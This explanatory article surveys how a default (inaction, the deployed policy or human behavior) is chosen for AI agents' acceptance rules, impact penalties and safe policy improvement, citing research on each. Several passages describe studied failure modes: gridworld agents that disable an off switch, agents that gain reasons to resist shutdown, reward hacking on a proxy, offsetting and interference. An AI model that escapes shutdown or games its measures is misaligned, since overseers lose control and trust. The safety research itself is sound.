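# Choosing the default an AI agent must improve upon: inaction, the deployed policy or human behavior

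## The acceptance rule and the three candidate defaults

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, usually over many steps, for example to steer a car, set prices or maintain a company's software. Designers usually build one by writing down a numerical objective and searching for the behavior that scores highest on it. Under some proposals for limiting agents, the designer instead accepts any behavior that does at least as well as a *default* (often called a "baseline" in the technical literature). The default is another course of events, such as leaving things alone, keeping the system already in use or letting people do the work. The better the default, the less the limit permits, from almost anything when the default is poor to possibly nothing when it is very good.

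Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, give an everyday reason for wanting such a comparison. A hospital or an investment firm has a batch of data from its current strategy, and an algorithm can use them to compute a new one. The manager will usually refuse to try the new strategy without some guarantee of how it will perform against the current one. Safety researchers have another reason. Designers cannot write down everything they want, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that maximizing a flawed objective tends to end in disaster when the agent is sufficiently capable.

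### Policy, value and the rule

A *policy* specifies, for every situation the agent could be in, which action it takes or the probability of each possible action. As the agent follows a policy, the world passes through a series of states, called a history. Each state has a *reward*, a number that reflects the designer's preferences. The *value* of a history is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones counting for less. Because chance plays a part, one policy can produce many histories. The *expected value* of a policy p, written V(p), is the average of their values, weighted by probability. A policy that yields 10 nine times in ten and −50 otherwise has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. A policy that always yields 4 has the same expected value, so V does not distinguish between them.

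The same notation covers agents that decide once per case. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies policies that assign each patient to treatment or no treatment, and V is then the average outcome across patients.

With these terms the *acceptance rule* takes one line:

**accept policy p if V(p) ≥ V(d) + m**

Here d is the default and m is the *margin*, the improvement over the default that the designer requires. A margin of zero means "no worse". Petrik and colleagues call a policy safe when it meets the rule with a margin of zero, and then look for the policy with the largest margin they can guarantee. A negative margin allows some loss. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) describes a learner that may lose at most 10% of the revenue that the default version of a website would have earned, so m = −0.1 × V(d). The limit applies to the running total at all times,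 so the learner cannot lose heavily at first and make it up later.

Machine learning theorists more often measure a policy by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in the later *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), object that a policy can fall short of the best and still do good, so regret cannot distinguish beneficial policies from harmful ones. If the best policy would score 100, a policy that scores 60 has a regret of 40 whether the world without it would have scored 20 or 90.

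A default sets the point below which an outcome counts as harm, but it doesn't measure how severe the harm is. A robot that knocks over a vase and a robot that levels a city both leave things worse than if there were no robot. Marklund and colleagues therefore add a second reference point, the value of a world whose course is unrelated to what people want, and measure a disaster's severity by how far the agent has moved the outcome from the default toward that point.

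The V in the rule is also the true value, as the designer judges it. In practice somebody has to estimate V, often with a proxy such as a test score, and a policy can then pass the rule on the proxy while having a lower true value than the default. Choosing a default doesn't correct a bad measure of value. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, whose work Marklund and colleagues review, base their definition of reward hacking on this gap, where the policy beats a chosen reference policy on the proxy but does worse than it on the real objective.

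### Three defaults

*Inaction* is the course of events in which the agent does nothing, or in which nobody deployed it; the exact definition matters a good deal. The world can still change under this default. In a toy example from Marklund and colleagues, the no-agent default is worth about 7.8. Roughly 4.1 of that comes from the good state the world is already in, and the other 3.7 from improvements that people keep making on their own, so an agent that only preserved the present state would fall well short of the default.

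The *deployed policy* is the one now in use, which a candidate would replace. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) describes a small-scale version in which a user gives an agent feedback, the agent changes its policy, and the user compares demonstrations of the old and new behavior to decide whether to keep the change or return to the old policy.

The *human behavior* default is what people do, or would do, in the agent's place. In 2021, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a version for agents that can hand any decision to a human. Her default is the expected performance of an agent that hands over every decision.

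The three defaults can coincide. In their earlier paper, Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that a utility company buys to maintain an energy grid's software. If the agent does nothing, the company's staff keep running the grid as they do today, so inaction, the deployed policy and human behavior all have the same value. The defaults differ once an automated controller has taken over and the staff have moved on, because inaction may then mean that nobody is running the grid.

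### Value floors and distance penalties

With m = 0 the acceptance rule is a *value floor*: it forbids policies that do worse than the default and leaves everything above it open. It never forbids a rescue, if a rescue means that things go better than they would have under the default. A *distance penalty* uses the same default differently. It charges the agent for bringing about a world that differs from the default, whether the difference is good or bad. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form, which in words is

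**reward = task reward − λ × distance between the actual state and the default state**

where λ is the price per unit of distance. Take a flood that will kill ten people if the agent does nothing. One action saves all ten, and another drowns ten more. Measured in deaths, both outcomes lie ten away from the default, and both cost the agent 10λ. A value floor permits the rescue and forbids the drowning.

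Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) recognized this difficulty in their own proposal in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. Their agent maximizes u − μR, where u is a bounded score for the task, R is an unbounded penalty for making the world differ from one in which the agent was never switched on, and μ is the penalty's weight. The penalty would stop such an agent from aiming a laser at an asteroid on course for Earth. Their workaround uses two agents. Each computes one coordinate of the aim but optimizes only for the case in which the other is off, where the laser would miss anyway.

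They accept this because a value floor requires designers to define negative impacts ahead of time, which they think nobody can do successfully. Although people want low *negative* impact, a distance penalty seems to avoid the need to define it. Lindner and colleagues doubt this. In their example, an AI runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It therefore prefers a reaction with a little waste, most of it toxic, to one with more waste, all of it harmless. Raising λ far enough just shuts the plant down. The same kind of penalty would discourage the agent from capturing carbon dioxide at no cost alongside its other work. So a distance penalty still depends on some judgment of what is good, but mostly hides where that judgment enters.

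Penalizing any change in what an agent can still achieve, rather than only decreases, does have an advantage, though. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compared the two penalties in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. One of their simulated grids contained an off switch that would end the run before the agent reached its goal. With inaction as the default, agents penalized only for decreases disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. This is probably because an agent that escapes shutdown can achieve more than it could in the default, and a penalty on decreases ignores gains. The difference disappeared in another test grid, where an interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the run. Krakovna and colleagues also note that penalizing every change can get in the way of desirable ones.

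Their one-sided penalty resembles the value floor, but it measures what the agent can reach, while V measures how well things go for people. A value floor forbids disabling the switch only if the designer's V puts enough weight on being able to stop the agent. The floor also lets gains offset losses, so a policy that poisons one river and cleans two others can pass, whereas a distance penalty would count all three changes against it.

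### When no policy passes

When m = 0, the default satisfies the acceptance rule, because V(d) ≥ V(d) is always true. At least one acceptable policy therefore exists, as long as someone can still carry out the default. If m is above zero, the default fails, because V(d) ≥ V(d) + m is always false. Some other policy must then have a value at least m higher than the default's, and there may be no such policy.

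This can happen when the default is already optimal. Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, require a strict improvement over every policy that treats everyone the same, which excludes the default just as a tiny positive margin would. If a drug helps every type of patient, for example, no policy can improve on treating everyone.

The answer can also depend on which alternatives we consider. Petrik and colleagues construct a case with two possible models of the world and no way to know which is true. The default earns 2 under the first model and 1 under the second. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and another earns 2 and 2. Each beats the default by 1 under one model but only matches it under the other, so neither guarantees an improvement. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss guarantees an expected improvement of one half under both models.

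The data may also be too limited to tell whether a policy improves on the default. Bastani and colleagues prove that establishing whether an improving policy exists takes no more data than finding one, and takes less under certain conditions on the search method. So an organization may learn that a policy better than its default exists without learning which policy it is. That is a reason to collect more data or run a trial before giving up.

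Anyone who sets a positive margin should therefore name a fallback for when every candidate fails. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), the driving system adopts a candidate if a cautious estimate of its value exceeds the current policy's, and otherwise keeps the current policy. The algorithms in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) may return "No Solution Found", in which case the user goes back to the previous decision mechanism. This approach may not be usable when a decision is required and no previous mechanism exists. It also allows a useless algorithm that never deploys a bad policy because it always returns "No Solution Found".

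A fallback can also work case by case. The policies that Sawarni and colleagues study may abstain on a particular patient and leave the choice to a safe default or an expert. The fallback can differ from the default that the system must improve upon. For example, a firm that judges its system against human performance may have no staff left to take the work back.

So far the comparison has used true values. When values are estimated, even the default can fail the acceptance rule at m = 0. A standard test compares a pessimistic estimate of the candidate with an optimistic estimate of the default. If the data put the default's value between 8 and 12, and the default is tested as its own candidate, the test compares 8 with 12 and rejects it. Petrik and colleagues avoid this by evaluating both policies under the same assumptions about the world, one set at a time, so the default's improvement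 over itself is always exactly zero.

### An invented case: the water plant

In this invented example, an agent doses treatment chemicals at a water plant, and the measure of success is the number of contamination incidents per year. Engineers have proposed three candidate policies, A, B and C.

| Course of events | Contamination incidents per year |
|---|---|
| No dosing (inaction) | 40 |
| Deployed controller | 12 |
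| Human operators | 9 |
| Candidate A | 15 |
| Candidate B | 10 |
| Candidate C | 4 |

Fewer incidents are better, so V is minus the yearly count, which gives −40 with no dosing, −12 under the deployed controller and −9 under the human operators. We assume that the figures are exact long-run averages and that every incident is equally bad.

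## Defining inaction: what counts as doing nothing

The water plant's table lists 40 contamination incidents under inaction, on the assumption that nobody doses the water. Inaction could also mean not installing the new agent, in which case the deployed controller would keep dosing and the plant would have 12 incidents a year. Candidate A, with 15, is better than 40 but worse than 12, so whether it passes depends on how inaction is defined.

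### Never deployed, or present and idle

Armstrong and Levinstein define a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on by imagining that the start signal runs along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The default is the world as it would probably be if the gas had done so. People who found the AI still off would probably try again, so this default, taken literally, contains the same AI a few minutes later. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest designing the AI to leave such later attempts out of its calculation. Similarly, a company that turns down one agent may buy a competitor's. Anyone who defines inaction as "never deployed" therefore has to specify what people would do instead.

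In most later work, the agent is present in the world and takes a *no-op*, an action that does nothing for one time step. Krakovna and colleagues stipulate that a no-op has the same effect as turning the agent off for that step. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) suggests using an empty string as the no-op for a system that produces text.

Lindner and colleagues point out that the two definitions differ whenever the agent's presence alone changes the world. If operators stop watching the gauges because they have an agent, an idle agent leaves the plant worse off than no agent would. Armstrong and Levinstein propose hiding from people whether the AI is on, so that only its decisions could affect the world, but this is hardly possible for an agent that works alongside staff.

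A no-op is easier to compute than "never deployed", because a simulator can run a no-op, while "never deployed" requires forecasting what people would do without the agent. Researchers sometimes use random actions instead, for example as the zero point when scoring game-playing agents. Marklund and colleagues object that random actions are nearly harmless in some environments and disastrous in others, so their value isn't comparable across environments.

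### The default inside the penalty

Most of the work on defining inaction concerns distance penalties. For a single time step t, the formula for the agent's reward becomes

**r(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)**

where r is the task reward and d is the distance between the actual state sₜ and the default state bₜ. Let s₀ be the state at the start, and let N(s) be the state that follows s after one no-op. There are three standard choices for bₜ:

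- **Starting-state default:** bₜ = s₀, the world as the agent found it.
- **Initial inaction default:** bₜ = Nᵗ(s₀), the result of t no-ops in a row from the start. This is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- **Stepwise inaction default:** bₜ = N(sₜ₋₁), the world as it would be now if the agent had taken a no-op in place of its latest action.

Suppose a kitchen robot starts at noon, puts a cup on the shelf at 12:03 and wipes the table at 12:05. At 12:05, the starting-state default has the clock at noon, the cup on the table and the table dirty. Initial inaction differs only in the clock, which reads 12:05. Under stepwise inaction, the cup is on the shelf and the table is still dirty. When chance plays a part, N gives a probability distribution over possible states instead of a single state.

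Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise version in *Conservative Agency*. It penalizes the agent once for each action, when the agent acts, and does not penalize a no-op. This version remains in use; *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes Turner and colleagues' penalty as a comparison with a designated default action at each step.

The distance d is a separate choice. *Unreachability* measures how hard it is to get from the actual state to the default state. *Relative reachability* takes every possible state, measures how much harder it is to reach from the actual state than from the default, and averages the losses. *Attainable utility*, which Turner and colleagues proposed, measures how much the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals has changed.

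### Interference and offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues simulated a small restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a customer, who will eat it, and a robot has to cross the room. Under the starting-state default, the robot is penalized if the dish is eaten, because the world then differs from how the robot found it. The robot can avoid this penalty by taking the dish off the belt. This is *interference*, which means stopping a change that the agent did not cause in order to keep the world near the default. Both inaction defaults already include the customer eating the dish, so the robot gains nothing by taking it.

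Suppose a vase on the belt will break if it reaches the end, and the robot gets a reward of 50 points for taking it off. The run lasts 20 steps, and the robot loses 1 point for every step in which the world differs from the default. Under initial inaction, the vase breaks because a robot that did nothing would not have saved it. A robot that takes the vase off in the first step and leaves it there loses about 19 points and ends with 31. A robot that puts the vase back and lets it break loses points for only a few steps, say 4, and ends with 46. Undoing one's own earlier actions to return toward the default is called *offsetting*.

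Stepwise inaction removes the incentive to put the vase back. The robot receives one penalty, when it rescues the vase. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase where it is and incurs no further penalty, while putting it back would deviate from the baseline again.

On both belts, an object will be destroyed unless the robot acts. The cases differ only in that people want the sushi eaten and the vase kept intact. The starting-state default correctly favors saving the vase, but it also favors saving the sushi, which is wrong.

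A value floor, which requires only that the robot do no worse than the default, creates no incentive to offset. The rescued vase is worth more than the broken one, so the robot gains nothing by breaking the vase after rescuing it. The floor still permits this, because the outcome is no worse than the default.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) define interference exactly in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy would score higher than the default policy when the task reward is removed and only the term meant to prevent side effects remains. The researchers prove that their method, which uses initial inaction, creates no such incentive in a deterministic environment.

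Chance makes inaction harder to define. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a person walking into a room has a one in ten chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should neither prevent the accident when it would happen nor break the vase on other occasions. So it has to compare the outcome with what would have happened on that particular occasion if it had done nothing. Comparing averages isn't enough, because an agent could always hold the person back, smash the vase itself one time in ten, and leave the overall chance of a broken vase at 10%. A simulator can replay the same occasion with and without the agent, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this in the real world.

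### Testing the defaults in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the defaults in their 2018 paper, which they revised in 2019 to include stepwise inaction. They used *gridworlds*, small simulated grids where an agent moves one square at a time. A simple learning agent practiced for 10,000 runs in each world, exploring less and less over the first 9,000. The researchers tested every default with every distance measure at eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300, and kept the best weight for each combination. They gave each agent a score it could not observe, with 1 for the best behavior and 0 for the undesired behavior, and averaged the scores over 20 repetitions.

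A third world, alongside the sushi and vase worlds, has a box blocking the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner it can't be moved out of, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The table shows results for the version of relative reachability that also counts delays in reaching a state.

| World | Undesired behavior | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
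|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking the customer's dish | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Vase | Putting the vase back to break | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Box | Pushing the box into a corner | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. Adding a penalty with the wrong default lowered both scores to 0, so the penalty itself caused the bad behavior. In the box world, the agent without a penalty scored 0, and the penalty prevented the damage.

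The results also depended on the distance measure. Unreachability failed in the box world with every default, because pushing the box in either direction makes an exact return impossible, and the measure gives both pushes the maximum penalty. Initial inaction worked in the vase world when the penalty covered only irreversible losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent received no penalty for it and had nothing to offset.

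Turner and colleagues found the same pattern for attainable utility with agents that planned nine steps ahead in five gridworlds. Their starting-state agent blocked a moving pallet that it should have left alone, their initial inaction agent put a rescued vase back on the belt, and their stepwise agent passed all five tests. These worlds are far too simple to show how often a real agent would interfere or offset, but they do show that a starting-state default can create an incentive to interfere and an initial inaction default can create an incentive to offset. None of the five tests included a task that requires a risky step the agent should undo afterward.

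### Harm that arrives later

An agent on a tall building lets go of a vase. One step later, the vase is intact in midair and will keep falling if the agent takes a no-op, so under stepwise inaction the fall is part of the default. When the vase hits the ground, it breaks in the default too, and the agent is never penalized for breaking it. Initial inaction penalizes the break without any additions, because in that default the agent never dropped the vase.

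The usual fix for stepwise inaction is an *inaction rollout*, a simulated future in which the agent takes only no-ops from some state onward. The designer runs one rollout from the actual state and another from the default state, and compares them. The vase breaks in the first rollout but not in the second, so the agent is penalized at the moment it lets go. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, giving each step less weight than the one before.

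Turner and colleagues give an example in which a comparison without rollouts misses most of an action's effect. An agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch, and the penalty is based on its ability to stay on. With the discount rate from their experiments, staying on forever is worth 250. If the agent waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, which is worth 249. The penalty for disabling it at once is therefore only 1. If the comparison instead uses a rollout in which the agent keeps waiting, the agent is shut down and the penalty rises to about 250.

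Rollouts have their own weakness, because they model the agent as doing nothing after its next action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. The rollout includes the takeoff but no attempt to land, so the agent is penalized for a fall it would have avoided. Lindner and colleagues suggest rolling out the agent's actual policy instead.

Another problem arises when the task requires an action with a delayed effect. In Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent has to open the front door to go to a store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under stepwise inaction with rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the default includes the open door and the coming breakage. Closing the door would save the vase but would not cancel the earlier penalty, so the agent has no reason to close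 it. Under initial inaction, the door is shut and the vase is whole in the default, so the agent can bring the world back toward the default by closing the door behind it.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes a worse case. A car has to drive along a straight road from A to B. After it accelerates, a no-op keeps it moving at the same speed. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. Suppose that reaching B earns a reward of 150, changing whether the pedestrian lives incurs a penalty of 100, and all other effects are negligible.

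Under stepwise inaction with rollouts, the car receives a penalty of 100 as soon as it accelerates, even if it later stops, because no-ops from then on would kill the pedestrian. At the light, driving on is the no-op and adds no penalty. If the penalty counts every difference, stopping adds another 100, because the pedestrian's survival now departs from the default. Driving on therefore scores 150 − 100 = 50, stopping scores 150 − 200 = −50, and never leaving A scores 0, so the car does best by running the pedestrian over. If the penalty counts only losses, neither stopping nor driving on adds a penalty at the light, and driving on is faster.

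Under initial inaction, the car never leaves A and the pedestrian is alive. If the penalty is applied once, at the end of the trip, driving on scores 50 and stopping scores 150, so the car stops.

A value floor can fail in the same way if the designer applies it to one action at a time. As the car approaches the light, the default leads to a collision, so an action that leads to a collision meets the floor. If the designer instead applies the floor once to the whole policy, with a default in which the car never left, it rules out driving on as long as V gives a life more weight than a trip.

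### The return to initial inaction

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues recommended initial inaction over the stepwise version. Their new method rewards the agent for staying able to complete tasks that people might give it later. This reward alone would encourage the agent to take the customer's sushi, since a later task might involve that dish. The method therefore simulates an agent that has done nothing since the start, and rewards the real agent only for tasks that both could complete. If the real agent could complete a task in three steps and the inactive one in five, the real agent is rewarded as if it needed five.

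Running the method with and without this comparison isolates the effect of the default. In the sushi world, the agent interfered once per run without the comparison and never with it. When a small neural network approximated the added reward, the comparison reduced average interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per run. In the other worlds, the comparison made no difference to side effects. The approximate version still caused about one side effect per run in the hardest puzzle, compared with three for an agent without the added reward.

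Going back to initial inaction brings back offsetting, but Vika argues that offsetting isn't always bad, since closing the door is offsetting too. It is bad when the agent undoes an effect that was part of the task's purpose. People want the vase off the belt, but nobody wanted the door open for its own sake. Vika proposes leaving this distinction to the task reward. Instead of earning 50 points once for taking the vase off the belt, the robot could earn 3 points for every step the vase stays off. It still loses 1 point per step for differing from the default, so keeping the vase safe gains it 2 points per step overall. The open door earns nothing, so the robot still has a reason to close it.

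Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this:

1. The states that follow completion can have side effects of their own. A reward large enough to stop the robot from putting the vase back may also be large enough for it to accept other damage in order to keep the vase where it is.
2. Many tasks have no finished state. A plant controller, for instance, earns its reward bit by bit for as long as the plant runs.
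3. An agent that earns reward for as long as the task stays done loses reward when somebody shuts it down, so it gains a reason to prevent that.

Vika's post also describes a variant that avoids some of these problems. The agent receives the reward once, and at that moment the default restarts from the current state. After the robot has collected its reward for the vase, the new default has the vase off the belt, and the robot has no continuing reward that would lead it to accept damage or resist shutdown. Rollouts are still necessary at each restart so that the agent is penalized for any harm already on its way. But the variant only works when rewards are rare and mark real completion, so it doesn't answer the second objection.

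Lindner and colleagues prefer to have the designer draw a causal graph of the task. The agent could then undo anything except what the graph lists as a consequence of reaching the goal. This approach also requires a distinct goal, as well as a correct graph.

Naiff and Goel consider short-term offsetting mostly harmless and often useful, as with the door. But an agent that tries to reverse what it did long ago may do severe harm, because people have since made decisions that depend on the change. For an agent that runs for years, Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans for a limited period and its actions are compared with doing nothing since the start of that period.

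### When a no-op causes a crash

A no-op is usually harmless for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues note that for a car on a highway, doing nothing probably means a crash. Under stepwise inaction, a crash is then the default at almost every moment of the drive. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) point out that on a winding road, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. Under an acceptance rule, almost any way of driving passes because it is better than a crash.

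Initial inaction avoids the problem if the trip starts from a parking space, but not if the agent takes over from a human driver at full speed.

Designers can replace the no-op with a simple policy that is known to be safe, such as following the road. Writing such a policy takes expert knowledge, and Lindner and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem for tasks that need continuous control. In the comments on Vika's post, the user TurnTrout suggests training a deliberately simple policy to represent what would normally happen. In both cases the default is a way of acting rather than inaction, and the designer has to defend that choice much as they would defend keeping the deployed policy.

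This stems from a disagreement about what the default is for. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent what would happen anyway, so that the agent isn't penalized for events it didn't cause. On this view the default can be terrible, though whether to excuse an agent for harm it merely allows is a separate question. Lindner and colleagues want the default to be a safe policy. The car example supports their view. Letting go of the wheel is dangerous only because the agent took the wheel, so a crash after a no-op is hardly something that would have happened anyway.

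### Chaotic environments and the agent that never acts

Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins by one vote. The AI has changed who governs, but many other trivial events that morning could have done the same, and Armstrong and Levinstein don't want this to count as a large impact.

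Lindner and colleagues argue that in a chaotic environment every ordinary action leads to a world far from the default. A distance penalty may then be large even for harmless actions. Suppose that any movement puts the world about 100 units from the default, a seriously harmful movement puts it at 105, and the task is worth 10 points. If the penalty is λ times the distance, the agent acts only when λ is below 0.1, since otherwise the penalty cancels the reward. But then the penalty for the harmful movement is less than half a point larger than the penalty for the harmless one, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid harm.

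This is less of a problem when only unusual actions have chaotic effects. Lindner and colleagues mention firing onboard weapons, which an agent doesn't need to do in its normal work. The problem becomes more serious as agents improve, because an agent that can predict the distant consequences of moving a cup is also penalized for them.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing the world coarsely and comparing probabilities. They would pick millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of their values. Nobody can predict before the election that eating apricots for breakfast will help Alice, so the choice of breakfast barely changes the probabilities, while an AI that took over the world's economy would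 change a great many of them.

Lindner and colleagues find the idea promising, though in 2021 they knew of no penalty that used it. They doubt that coarse descriptions alone are enough, because chaotic effects also appear in coarse quantities such as the weather, and because an advanced agent may change how it represents the world. Comparing probabilities also conflicts with what Krakovna and colleagues want when chance is involved. An agent that holds the person back and smashes the vase itself one time in ten leaves the probability that the vase breaks unchanged.

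Chaos is less of a problem for the acceptance rule because V is an average over possible histories. An action that is as likely to turn a win for Alice into a win for Bob as the reverse leaves V about the same. However, the wide spread of outcomes makes V harder to estimate.

### The value of a world without the agent

Marklund and colleagues return to "never deployed" but define a value instead of a state. Their model has one set of rules for how the world changes after each of the agent's actions and another for how it changes without an agent. The no-agent value, V∅, is the expected value of the history that the no-agent rules produce from the moment the agent becomes available. The no-agent rules include everything people go on doing.

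Marklund and colleagues' second reference point is the *orthogonal value*, V⊥, the value of a world unrelated to what people want. Its history is drawn from the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. They give an example from Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. After a player has spent a long time on a city, V∅ is the value of the city and its further growth. A very simple distribution might wipe out the city by filling the grid with random blocks or with nothing but air. Neither is the worst possible result, which for a designer afraid of spiders might be a city of giant spiders. Marklund and colleagues don't use the worst result because they want a reference point for an AI that destroys things while pursuing something else, and such an AI has no reason to bring about what the designer fears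 most.

For a number η between 0 and 1, a policy with value V is *η-catastrophic* if

**V ≤ η · V⊥ + (1 − η) · V∅**

At η = 0, the condition covers any policy that does no better than the no-agent default (V∅). At η = 1, the policy has lost all the value that the default has over a world indifferent to human wishes (V⊥). The definition makes sense only if V∅ is higher than V⊥. Marklund and colleagues expect this in realistic cases but admit contrived exceptions, such as a world that starts out bad and that people keep making worse.

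The worked example is a 48 by 48 grid with one best square and one worst square. The state of the world is a position on the grid. It starts fairly close to the best square, and without an agent, people move it one square closer in four steps out of five. V∅ is about 7.8 in this example. The orthogonal value is 0, because a position chosen without regard to people's wishes is as likely to be near the worst square as near the best. A policy is therefore 0.5-catastrophic if its value is 3.9 or less.

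In this model, the deployed agent's actions move the world in place of human efforts, and one of those actions is to stay put. An agent that always stays put keeps the world at its starting position, which is worth about 4.1. If this idle agent is the default, a policy worth 5 would pass the acceptance rule at a margin of zero, even though people would have reached a value of 7.8 without any agent. The idle agent is 0.47-catastrophic by Marklund and colleagues' definition.

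## Using the deployed policy: testing a replacement against it

When an organization already runs a system, doing nothing means keeping the deployed policy, and running that policy has left a record of situations, actions and results. *Safe policy improvement* methods use this record to judge a candidate replacement. They replace the deployed policy only if the data show, with a stated confidence, that the candidate is no worse. This is difficult because the record comes from the deployed policy, and nobody has run the candidate.

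### The basic test

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the deployed policy and record each situation, the action and the result.
2. Train a candidate on part of the record, and use the rest to estimate the candidate's value and the uncertainty of that estimate.
3. Replace the deployed policy only if the pessimistic end of the estimate is at least as good as the deployed policy's value. Otherwise keep the deployed policy and collect more data.

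At the water plant, the deployed controller has 12 contamination incidents a year. Suppose this figure is still exact, because the controller has run for a long time, but the engineers now have to estimate the figure for Candidate B, and their estimate is 10. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in this estimate. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the estimate gives a one-sided 95% upper bound. Bounds calculated this way lie above the true count about 95 times in 100.

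| Standard error | 95% upper bound | Result against 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 + 1.645 × 1.5 ≈ 12.5 | Candidate fails |
| 1.0 | 10 + 1.645 × 1.0 ≈ 11.6 | Candidate passes |

The standard error usually shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so reducing it from 1.5 to 1.0 takes 2.25 times as much data. A candidate that fails isn't necessarily worse than the controller. If B's true average is 10, it passes only about 38% of the time with a standard error of 1.5, and 64% of the time with 1.0. The test rejects B this often because it limits the chance of accepting a candidate no better than the controller to 5%.

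Suppose the 12 is also an estimate, and both estimates have a standard error of 1.0. It is then better to estimate the difference directly than to compare two separate bounds, because a wet year adds incidents under either policy, so the two errors can be correlated. If their correlation is 0.5, the difference of 2 has a standard error of 1.0, so its lower bound is about 0.4 and B passes. If the errors are independent, the lower bound is about −0.3 and B fails.

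The engineers also need to keep the training data separate from the test data and count the candidates they test. If they test twenty candidates that are exactly as good as the controller, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

### Estimating a new policy from old data

Reweighting the record is one way to get the estimate. Suppose that when the water is muddy, the controller chooses a high dose 20% of the time and the candidate would choose it 80% of the time. Each recorded muddy day then gets a weight equal to the candidate's probability of choosing that day's dose divided by the controller's, which is 4 for a high dose and 1/4 for a low one. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* applies this to whole stretches of driving by multiplying the ratios for every decision. It then resamples the recorded stretches many times to find a lower bound on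 the candidate's value.

Multiplying the ratios makes the estimate unstable. A run of ten muddy days, each with a high dose, gets a weight of about a million, and the controller produces such a run about once in ten million. The estimate therefore depends on a few very unusual records. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) note in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that the data these methods need grow exponentially with the number of steps.

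The test's reliability also depends on the choice of bound. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) reports that resampling bounds like the one in the driving system tend to be too optimistic. Bounds that assume a bell-shaped error, like the 1.645 above, are unreliable when there are few runs, and one method that avoids the assumption tends to be too cautious. The driving system earned 44.7% more reward than a standard learning method when other cars cut in suddenly, and 108.2% more in emergency braking. But it also switches to a rule-based driver whenever that looks better, so these gains can't be attributed to the test alone.

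Another way is to build a model of the plant from the record and calculate the candidate's value in it. This uses data more efficiently, but the model is poor wherever the deployed policy rarely acted. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes how value estimates for rarely recorded actions therefore rest on extrapolation, and how their errors can spread to the estimates for other actions during training. Researchers have found several ways to deal with this.

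### Mixing the old and new policies by state

The basic test accepts or rejects a candidate as a whole. Suppose new dosing would prevent 2 incidents a year on ordinary days, give or take 1, and 1 incident a year during floods, give or take 4. The flood estimate is less certain because the record contains few floods. In the worst case, the new dosing prevents 1 incident on ordinary days and adds 3 during floods, so the test rejects it. A policy that uses the new dosing on ordinary days and the old dosing during floods would prevent at least 1 incident a year.

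Petrik and colleagues look for such mixtures with a method called *robust baseline regret*. They start with a model of the environment and, for every action in every state, a limit on how wrong the model's probabilities can be. Let Ξ be the set of all models within those limits. The method chooses the policy p that maximizes

**the minimum, over all models ξ in Ξ, of V(p, ξ) − V(d, ξ)**

Here V(p, ξ) is the value policy p would have if ξ were the true model. The deployed policy d scores zero, so the best policy scores at least zero. If the true model is in Ξ, the best policy is therefore no worse than d.

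In the flood example, we could choose the dosing for each kind of day separately. Usually, though, an action also changes which states come next, and Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the best mixture is then NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. For their practical version, they assume that the model is exactly right about the deployed policy's own actions, which makes V(d, ξ) the same under every model and the problem easy to solve. They defend this assumption by arguing that the data usually come from running the deployed policy, and that errors in the model often affect both policies alike.

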